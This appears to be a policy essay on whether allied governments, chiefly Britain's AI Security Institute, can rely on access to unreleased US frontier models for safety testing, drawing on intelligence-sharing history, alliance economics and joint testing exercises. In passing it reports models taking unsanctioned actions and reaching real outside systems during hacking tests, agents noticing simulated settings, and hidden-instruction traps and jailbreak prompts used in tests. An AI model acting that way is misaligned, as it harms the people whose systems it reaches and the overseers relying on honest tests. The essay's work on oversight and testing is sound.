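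Ukraine, which has no defence treaty with the United States, lost access to US intelligence for about a week in March 2025. The CIA's director confirmed the pause on 5 March, five days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued on camera at the White House. Washington wanted to push Ukraine towards peace talks. Some reports said that warnings of incoming attacks continued while help with strikes inside Russia stopped. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a system that supplied Maxar's images. Washington resumed sharing intelligence on 11 March, the day Ukraine accepted a proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

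Only the McMahon Act came close to a full break, and only in one field. In the other cases some intelligence kept flowing. Washington's motives had little to do with whether the partner could keep a secret, except partly in 1946. The length of each suspension depended largely on how Washington had imposed it. Ending the 1946 suspension required Congress to amend the law, which it did in 1958, and New Zealand had to wait out a policy that several presidents had kept. In 1973 and 2025 the White House suspended sharing to apply pressure and could resume it with another order, so such suspensions end quickly but are also easy to repeat.

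These cases show that a weaker partner rarely ends the exchange in response to a suspension. New Zealand, for example, could have closed its listening stations to the Americans but chose not to. The cases can't show how often suspensions happen, because governments don't announce most of them and decades of routine cooperation go unreported.

### Mythos from April to July

At first Anthropic appears to have decided for itself which outsiders could use its most capable model. It did not release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", according to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. The Decoder reported that about 50 companies had access in April. AISI was one of the few foreign government bodies among the early testers, and it kept its access as the model changed. In May it tested a newer version, which completed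 "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had solved Cooling Tower before.

The US government became more involved in June, when the executive order set up the voluntary government review. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the Mythos launch as a collaboration with the US government.

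Three days later the collaboration broke down. The Commerce Department's export-control directive barred foreign nationals from both models. According to Brookings, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the software company Bike4Mind's archive page for the system card, dates the suspension to 12 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

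The directive made no exception for the closest allies. Its quick end is weak evidence that allies have influence in Washington, because American customers had also lost the models and presumably wanted them back just as much. An order that cut off only foreigners might have lasted longer, because no Americans would have lost access.

AISI was testing Mythos 5 again within weeks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs in the July tests that went wrong. It also reports that AISI has since stopped giving models open internet access as standard in such tests.

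### The gap in September

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting AISI test Mythos 5.1. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

AISI could still examine Fable 5.1, which anyone could use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. So AISI lost access in the weeks before release and access to Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards.

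According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave in July and was well placed to check whether the new version was really better, but it could not do so before the launch. In the new model's system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, presumably including AISI's tests in July.

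On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, again without AISI's tests, according to Kelly. President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York the same day. On 24 September Politico reported the White House's request for American review to come first, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg a day later, according to Stan. The senior US official who explained the request said it had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, so either the policy was new or it had not previously delayed AISI's tests until after a launch.

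Washington may not have been the only cause of the gap. eWeek reports that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the July incident, which alone could have delayed AISI's tests of Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did get access, which suggests that nationality was the reason. However, the system card says METR, an American evaluator, tested the new model's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic could have allowed those tests during the pause. The request to OpenAI is better evidence that Washington was responsible, because Anthropic's pause cannot explain why a competitor would leave AISI out too. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request.

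### What Britain got back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. American developers could now give AISI early access "without running afoul of" the administration, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The companies were again allowed to share, but were not required to. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

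Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the news in a speech the following Monday. He said the government had worked closely with Washington so that AISI would "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. He also said that AISI had access to Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model, which the company had withheld because of safety concerns, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

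Access to Gemini 4 Argon is valuable, but it is little evidence about the reversal. The reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind had already promised AISI priority access in its memorandum. AISI might well have had Argon even if the White House had never changed its mind. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November are a more useful comparison.

Relations with Anthropic had visibly recovered by 23 October, when the company and AISI published separate investigations of the July incident side by side. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card published two days later, lists a section called "UK AISI Testing". AISI could hardly have tested the model, reported its results and had them included in two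 days, so it very probably had access before the release. The section is in the chapter on alignment, which covers how the model tends to behave, so it is not evidence that AISI also ran its usual hacking tests before the release.

The evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, is less clear. On 1 December, AISI published results from tests with the model's cyber safeguards disabled (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Ordinary customers cannot get that version, so OpenAI must have cooperated. But AISI did not give the test dates, and it could have run the tests after the launch.

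The date matters because the results were important. The testers used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI expects to test other laboratories' models, so it had apparently not yet run Mythos 5.2 on Zero Energy.

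### The EU's wait and a deal tied to trade

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 just as Britain was missing out on Mythos 5.1. A Commission spokesman announced the access on 10 September, three months after the model's launch and five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos Preview, crediting "constructive engagement" with the company. The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) also reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

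The two companies made different choices about the same agency, so American policy towards Europe can't alone explain ENISA's wait for one company's model. Negotiation eventually got ENISA a powerful model, but Anthropic had replaced it nine days earlier. That hardly matters for finding security holes in European software, but it was too late to give ENISA advance warning of what the newest model could do.

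Formal agreements between governments have been no more dependable. The United States and Britain signed their Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, and Washington suspended it that December. American officials were unhappy with progress in wider trade talks, including disputes over British food standards and a tax on large digital companies. The deal was easy to suspend because it was a memorandum that would take effect only alongside progress on the wider trade deal.

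The suspension seems to have had little effect on AISI. Four months later it was testing Mythos Preview, because its access came from Anthropic and the technology deal had never promised it any models. So a trade dispute need not affect testing. But it could if a future agreement covered both model access and tariffs, which is a good reason for Merchant's advice that Australia keep them apart.

Washington may also attach conditions about an ally's other partnerships. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported in August, which warned that countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, so it could be read as also covering a joint project among allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

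### Two readings of the October reversal

The hopeful reading is that the alliance worked. A British minister lobbied, and Washington gave way 17 days after the request became public. That was much faster than the twelve years Britain waited after the McMahon Act, or the 24 New Zealand waited. Anthropic and AISI were soon publishing together, and AISI's results appeared in the next Mythos system card. On this view, the September request was a clumsy attempt to put American security first, and officials corrected it once they understood how it would harm a close ally.

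On a suspicious reading, Washington showed that it can stop access whenever it likes. It did so without a law, a published order or any public warning, and it has not published the terms on which it relented. Two restrictions in four months, one through export controls and one through a private request, suggest that officials will find a way to restrict access whenever they want to.

The speed of the reversal is less reassuring than it looks, because new models arrive so often. In the about 40 days from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal, four new models from the two companies reached customers without AISI's tests. Washington could restore AISI's access to future models, but not the weeks of warning it would have had about those four. A six-week pause would have mattered little in 1973, but in the autumn of 2026 it covered two rounds of launches.

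Washington's reversal is weak evidence that its promises of access can be relied on. In the repeated game, a host that withholds during a brief alarm will resume sharing when the alarm is over, because the exchange is worth having again. A host that values the alliance highly and one that shares only when it suits its interests would both have resumed in October. British lobbying may also have mattered less than a wider change of mood in Washington. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer line on international safety work.

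Britain has no right of access that it could enforce, as the suspicious reading suggests, but the hopeful reading is a better guide to what will usually happen. AISI should expect early access to most models and an occasional refusal at short notice, perhaps for the model it most wants to see, since the host has more to lose by sharing an unusually dangerous model. Even generous partners would leave gaps. If the company and Washington each independently agreed to share nine models in ten, AISI would get about 81% of models and have roughly a one in three chance of getting five in a row.

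Several kinds of evidence could move that judgement:

- **Dates of access.** If American and British testers get the next restricted model at about the same time, the reversal is real. If AISI regularly gets models only days before launch, the September policy has survived in a milder form.
- **The reason for the reversal.** British or American papers might show that Washington changed its mind about the principle. They might instead show that it had finished reviewing those particular models, or that Britain gave something in return.
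- **Written terms.** A commitment to give notice, state a reason and set an end date for any restriction would make a refusal more embarrassing. Washington's willingness to sign one would itself be informative, since a government that intended to keep the promise would lose little by writing it down.
- **Access during a quarrel.** The most telling case would be a serious trade dispute, or a damaging AISI report on an American model just before its launch. If AISI still received the next model on time, Britain would have good grounds for relying on its access.

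## Does contributing work buy access?

A government with no enforceable promise of access can try to make itself worth keeping as a partner. Merchant's plan for Australia rests on this idea, and Britain has tried it on the largest scale. A long-standing economic theory gives reason to doubt that small allies will contribute much to a common cause, but it also suggests when they might be rewarded for contributing.

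In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser asked why the larger members of NATO spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones. They treated deterrence as a public good, meaning that its suppliers can't easily keep others from benefiting and an extra beneficiary adds little or no cost. An army that deters an attack on Germany also protects Belgium, whether or not Belgium has helped to pay for it.

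### Why a small ally may do nothing

Published safety work is a public good too. Suppose two allies both benefit from the total amount, G. Each values that total at v·ln(G), so every extra unit is worth less than the one before, and each pays 1 for every unit it supplies. An extra unit is worth v/G to a state, so the state keeps adding units until G equals v.

Let v be 10 for the large ally and 3 for the small one. On its own, the small ally would supply 3 units. In the alliance, the large ally supplies 10. The small ally would have to pay 1 for the next unit, which is then worth only 0.3 to it, so it supplies nothing. If it supplied 3 units, the large ally would cut its own work to 7 and the total would still be 10. Both allies are acting sensibly, but they end up with too little. An extra unit is worth 13/G to them together, so 13 units would be best.

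Olson and Zeckhauser checked their theory against NATO's figures for 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the 14 members they listed, larger economies tended to spend a larger share on defence, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.49. Portugal was the most striking exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7% while fighting an independence movement in Angola. A small ally will do more than the simple theory predicts if the work also serves its own purposes.

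Access to a model is different, because a company can give it to one tester and refuse it to another. Each additional tester also takes staff time and adds some risk of a leak. A host can therefore trade access for work. In the example, the large ally saves 3 if the small one takes over 3 units. Both gain if access is worth more than 3 to the small ally and costs the large ally less than 3 to give. Olson and Zeckhauser mention a similar case, in which states swap sites for military bases and need no common purpose.

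They thought small members had more bargaining power in NATO. A treaty bound the United States to defend them, and abandoning one would have helped the Soviet Union, so Washington couldn't convincingly threaten to do it. No treaty covers access to AI models. Washington can keep a model from an ally for six weeks without weakening its own defences much, and the ally has little to threaten in return.

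A state that wants to trade its work for access must also have something it can hold back. If it publishes all its work, the host gets that work without having to share any models.

### How the Five Eyes paid in kind

Secret intelligence can be traded because its owner can withhold it. Under the 1946 UKUSA agreement, Britain and the United States exchanged intercepted messages, the results of codebreaking, and translations. The smaller partners that joined later could not match American spending. They earned access largely by intercepting messages in places the Americans could not easily cover.

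By most accounts the partners divided the work roughly by geography. Britain had stations in what remained of its empire, including Cyprus and Hong Kong. Canada listened to the Soviet Arctic from stations such as Alert, at the northern tip of Ellesmere Island. Australia covered much of South-East Asia, and New Zealand the South Pacific. Many radio signals could be picked up only from certain places, so the American agency could not replace its partners' stations by spending more at its headquarters in Maryland.

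Australia also provided land, under a 1966 treaty with the United States, for a station at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, which began work in 1970. The station controls American spy satellites and receives what they collect. Its position deep inland made it hard for Soviet ships to eavesdrop on the signals coming down. Merchant cites Pine Gap as evidence that Washington trusts Australia with its most sensitive infrastructure. That is fair, but Washington also badly needed a site in that part of the world.

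In return, the smaller partners received far more intelligence than they could have collected themselves, along with American equipment and training. Australia, for example, gets warnings of missile launches. The Americans at first kept Australians out of some of the most sensitive work at Pine Gap, but Australian governments pressed for a larger role, and Australians now work throughout the station's operations.

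Even Britain has felt the need to keep proving its worth to the United States. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the American signals agency, the NSA, had paid its British counterpart, GCHQ, at least £100 million over about three years. One British planning paper advised that GCHQ "must pull its weight and be seen to pull its weight".

Historians still disagree about several parts of this bargain:

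- **How strict the division was.** Much of the record remains secret, and the agencies' areas overlapped. The tidy maps in some books may describe a plan better than they describe daily practice.
- **Whether the price was fair.** The smaller partners' financial costs were low for what they got. But Pine Gap was a likely Soviet nuclear target, and its intelligence supports American military operations that Australians did not choose. Desmond Ball, the leading scholar of the base, defended it for decades because it helped to verify arms-control treaties. In 2014 he said he could no longer justify it.
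- **What the payment was for.** Australia was fighting beside the United States in Vietnam when it agreed to host Pine Gap. Nobody can say how much of its later access came from the station, how much from the troops and how much from general friendship.

Well-placed territory has no exact equivalent in AI testing, since a model behaves much the same in Canberra as in California. The closest thing is probably knowledge of a language or of a particular threat, and much of the Network members' joint work has focused on language.

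### Three joint exercises

Members of the Network ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025.

| | Pilot (November 2024) | Languages (February 2025) | Agents (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, UK for hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
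| Tasks | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests in five categories | Fraud, leaks of private data, hacking challenges |
| Languages | 14, in the general-knowledge test | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leaks test |
| US listed as a participant | Yes | No | No |

The pilot was a rehearsal to find out whether three governments could run the same test and get the same answer. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same public questions to Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and their experts met every week to compare results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the question sets were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

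In their first tests of the same model on school maths problems, Singapore scored it at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%, although all three had given it eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

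On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the gap came instead from differences in prompting. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7 on a scale that combines precision and completeness. The Americans had spent more time on their instructions and had told the model to reason step by step, which raised its score by more than nine points over Britain's. An ally that received only a score from the host could misjudge the model by at least that much.

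The Americans also ran the general-knowledge test, on which Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But they had written all the worked examples in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise used native speakers. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages besides English, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the main tests, and Japan and Australia repeated some of them on their own systems. A third model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked its grades.

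Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but they don't identify which was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Defences against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

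The grading model was least reliable where governments most want to save on staff. Its grades differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Its most common mistake was to approve an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Local knowledge also mattered for legal questions. Canada's testers, who handled Cantonese, had a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping to copy it there would not have been wrong. Vij and colleagues ran the tests only once in most languages. They recommend repeating every test, using more graders and adapting prompts to each country's law and culture.

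### Testing agents

Members moved on to AI agents in the third exercise, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes as the largest so far. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. Testers gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

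*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents did badly, with average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. But the failures include both unsafe behaviour and incompetence. On some harmless tasks, an agent also failed if it could not work its tools, and such breakdowns occurred in around 30% of harmless tasks in English. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which makes their behaviour a poorer guide to what they would do with real bank accounts.

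Grading was harder as well. The two grading models' grades differed from people's about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because the models were too lenient. Seah and colleagues advise testers to agree in advance on what counts as a failure and to read the agent's whole course of action, since an agent may begin a fraud and stop halfway.

Britain led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two open models public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the computing budget for each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and nine months later it did not hold for Mythos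 Preview, which was still improving at the largest budget AISI allowed.

The testers also found bugs in their own test computers, which the models had run into on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but some low scores may have understated their ability.

### What the exercises could have bought

None of the exercises appears to have used an unreleased model. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were available to download, and the hacking tests used open models. The larger agent in the fraud tests is less certain, because it was a closed model that the testers did not name. However, Seah and colleagues cite its developer's description of its language abilities, which suggests it was already on sale.

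The United States helped lead the pilot, and NIST published the results, but the United States is not among the participants listed for either later exercise. Australia's accounts, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), don't mention it either. Japan AISI's notice, *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, refers to ten participating countries, but the reports name nine participants, counting the EU as one. The notice's figure may include all ten members of the Network.

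After the pilot, the other members worked without American testers, mostly on models they could test without anyone's permission, and published what they learned. This was useful science but a weak way to bargain for access, because American companies could and did read the results for free. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, draws on Singapore's work in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

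Small members did some of this work, although the simple theory predicts that they would have left it all to others. They took part because they also gained something for themselves, as Portugal did from its army. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and checked answers in Kiswahili, which no larger member was likely to do for it. Australia brought in researchers from five organisations, who gained practice in testing agents before the country had its own institute. These benefits are good reasons to join even if no company ever offers a model in return.

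### What each institute brings

Britain spends far more than the other members for which comparable figures exist. Merchant puts AISI's budget at £66 million a year (about A$132 million), against C$10 million (about A$11 million) for Canada's institute and A$7.5 million for Australia's. Britain spends nearly 18 times as much as Australia, with an economy only about twice the size. Size alone can't explain the difference, especially since the United States started its institute with just US$10 million. Britain seems to value the work more, partly because it wants the influence that comes with it.

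The money has paid for two different kinds of contribution. One is Inspect, AISI's testing software, which is free to everyone and which the institutes used in the pilot alongside Moonshot, a Singaporean tool. Sharing Inspect wins goodwill and makes results easier to compare, but AISI can't withhold it from a company that refuses access.

AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks that models must attack from start to finish, are much better for bargaining, because AISI can publish the results and keep the ranges to itself. The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

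OpenAI's newest models beat the range immediately. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

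Constantin also reports that AISI examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, only days before the launch. That is good evidence that Britain's early access to OpenAI's models returned after the White House reversed its request. But unless AISI had other access that it hasn't described, it had only four days, which was enough for runs that take 15 hours but not for the weeks of red-teaming and human studies that its fuller assessments need.

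OpenAI also benefited from the arrangement, because AISI's results supported the company's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Customers and regulators are more likely to believe a company's claims about how dangerous its model is if a government has tested it too.

Singapore and Japan have specialised in languages. Japan's National Institute of Informatics supplied one of the question sets for the multilingual exercise, and CADE's *Singapore unveils new AI governance initiatives to strengthen global safety standards* describes a Singaporean red-teaming challenge on cultural bias. The two countries could offer this expertise in exchange for early access to models. Japanese testers might find, for example, that a model explains in Japanese what it refuses to explain in English, and the company could fix the fault before launch.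 Jailbreaking results of around 50% suggest that such faults are worth looking for, although the tested models were well behind today's frontier.

Other members have mainly contributed guidance. The AI Security Institute describes a Singaporean paper on testing whole AI systems, including their tools and users, as well as the models inside them. A French paper advises institutes with little money to ask first what decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. This advice is sensible and may be more valuable to a small institute than another benchmark. Once it is published, though, any company or government can use it for free.

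### Whether the work earned the access

Britain has contributed the most and has had the deepest access of any foreign government, yet Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. Contributing work therefore does not guarantee access. It may still be necessary, but the evidence for that is weaker than Britain's success suggests.

When leading companies agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test new models before release, AISI had money and political attention but had hardly begun testing. Its access came partly before its work and made that work possible, because an institute can't build a record of testing frontier models without access to them. A newcomer such as Australia can't simply copy what AISI did after it got access.

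Britain is also unusual in too many other ways to show that contributing work buys access. It belongs to the Five Eyes, is home to Google DeepMind, and started earlier than anyone else. Any of these could have helped it get access. Singapore led much of the Network's joint work but, as far as is publicly known, has no comparable access to unreleased American models. That could be because it published its work, because it tested subjects that matter less to the US government, or because it is not an intelligence ally.

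The EU's experience suggests that a state can get some access by means other than contributing work. Its cybersecurity agency had no testing record comparable to AISI's, but it had the backing of a huge market and a new law, and it obtained access to Mythos 5. It did so only after the launch, so the case doesn't show that a state can get early access without contributing.

Useful work probably persuades companies more than it persuades Washington. OpenAI gains directly when AISI finds a weakness or confirms a rating. The White House gains less, because it has CAISI and its intelligence agencies, and it has concerns that a good test report can't settle. This would explain how AISI could be welcome in the laboratories and still lose access when American officials objected. To persuade Washington, an ally would have to offer something that American testers lack, which is the point of Merchant's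 three tests for a bargaining asset.

A comparison across states could distinguish between these explanations. For each major release, researchers would record when each Network member got the model, how long the member had it before launch and whether the member received a version without safeguards. They would compare this with the work each member had done in the previous year, separating published work from work that only the host or the company could see. They would also need to account for differences in alliances, market size and legal powers.

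Comparing Canada and Australia could help show whether contributing work leads to earlier access. Both belong to the Five Eyes and have small institutes, and neither has a frontier laboratory. If Australia took up classified cyber testing, as Merchant recommends, while Canada kept to published research, and Australia only then began to receive models earlier than Canada, its contribution would be the most likely reason. Japan and South Korea could serve as a similar pair outside the Five Eyes. If a state that had done little testing received models as early as AISI, that would show that contribution isn't necessary for early access.

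Such a study would have few cases, since there are only ten members and three leading American companies, and governments would keep some arrangements secret. A smaller test may come sooner. AISI expects to run other laboratories' models on the Zero Energy range, and those laboratories have seen from GPT-6.2 Astra's results what they could learn from it. If Anthropic and Google lend AISI their next models before launch, with safeguards off and for longer than four days, the range will have helped AISI get access that Inspect could not.

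## Can a state check an assessment it did not make?

Few institutes will ever run an unreleased model on a range like Zero Energy. Most recipient states will read about such tests afterwards, in a report by the developer, AISI or CAISI, and will have to decide how much of it to believe. If the report concludes that a new model can't take over a company's network, an official in Ottawa or Seoul would want to know four things:

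- whether the testers ran the test as they described it
- whether they ran it on the model that customers now use
- whether they drew out everything the model can do
- whether the conclusion follows from the results.

Testers can describe their own tests wrongly in good faith. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given the models access to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. It found the fourth after it began assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR and noticed a set that its search had missed. An outsider who read only a summary of these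 tests could not have spotted the error.

The tested model and the released one can also differ on purpose. Anthropic notes that AISI ran its July hacking tests on Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that come with public models such as Fable 5. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the results don't show how the public version would respond to a criminal.

Even sound test results may not support an assessment's conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim. An analyst can look for gaps in a published argument without access to the model, so a recipient state can begin this check by itself. It is much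 harder to judge from outside whether the testers drew out the model's full ability.

### What each level of access lets a tester establish

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside testers' access into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What a tester can establish |
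|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without refusals | Hidden standing instructions, safeguards in use, brief statements about internal tests | Obvious dangers and weak safeguards |
| 2, grey-box | Also further training on the tester's own data, and the probability of each possible next token | Also detailed test methods and settings | A more reliable upper limit on abilities |
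| 3, white-box | Also the model's internal calculations and full access to its safety filters | Also full internal reports, transcripts and details of training data | Hidden abilities, and signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |

With black-box access, a tester who reads the model's reasoning can often tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. But nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones the tester chooses. Grey-box access reduces this problem because testers can train away the model's refusals to see what it can do, and can read off the probability of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's internal calculations, where they may find an ability that no prompt brought out.

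Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for testing, following the EU's code of practice, though the developer may change the model considerably during that time. In practice testers get less. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI apparently had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with white-box access. The European Commission now has the legal power to demand this access but appears not to have used it.

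A company can also combine levels, giving a lot of information and little access to the model, or the reverse. A recipient state could therefore ask for the full internal reports and transcripts without asking for the model. A company that wanted to share less might offer what OpenAI once gave METR, a statement that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement takes almost no effort to give and rules out a direct contradiction, but an ally that gets only this still has to trust the company.

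In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate how much each kind of access raises the risk that someone will steal a company's model, tamper with it, bypass its safeguards or accidentally expose secrets. Their analysis for RUSI, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They judged the power to change a model's internals the most dangerous. They rated queries and evaluation results lowest overall, but saw a high risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data.

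They also match each risk with safeguards. A company can keep the weights in secured hardware and make testers' credentials expire automatically. Both sides can screen staff and review logs of each session. A contract can require testers to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

The ratings are expert judgements about partly hypothetical dangers, and Hurel and colleagues did not consider access for government evaluators. A company may be warier of a foreign government than of a private tester, because state-sponsored theft is one of its main worries. Still, the ranking suggests that a state should ask for test records before it asks for access to anything inside the model. Records show a good deal about how a test went, and a company risks less by sharing them.

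### Zero successes in 50 attempts

Suppose a developer reports that its model attacked a simulated hospital network 50 times and never succeeded. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 5.8%. At any higher success rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be below 5%. The reader can therefore put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 6% on the model's success rate. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

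An attacker who succeeded 6% of the time and could try 100 times would almost certainly get in at least once. To bring the limit down from 6% to 1%, the testers would need about 300 failed attempts in a row.

The calculation also accounts only for chance. It applies to the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers used. An attacker with better ones would have a different p, and the 50 failures provide little evidence about its value.

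Transcripts would probably reduce the doubt most. If they showed that the model's tools broke down in 20 of the attempts and that it refused to continue in another 15, those 35 failures would not show that the model lacked the skill.

| Attempts that count | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 5.8% |
| 30, without the broken tools | 9.5% |
| 15, without the refusals either | 18.1% |

These numbers are invented, but the Network's hacking exercise also had problems with faulty test computers. Refusals should count if the reader wants to know how well the safeguards work.

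The settings would show when the testers stopped each attempt. If they stopped at 2.5 million tokens while the model was still making progress, the 6% limit holds only for that budget, and the state could ask for results at double the budget.

A rerun by the state's own testers can catch a large error with little work. If the model succeeds 30% of the time with good elicitation, ten new attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. If it succeeds 5% of the time, they have only a 40% chance. A small rerun can therefore expose a badly run test, but a rerun with no successes is only weak evidence that the original test was sound. The state's testers should bring their own prompts and tools, because reusing the developer's setup would repeat its mistakes.

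### Curveball, the source the Americans could not question

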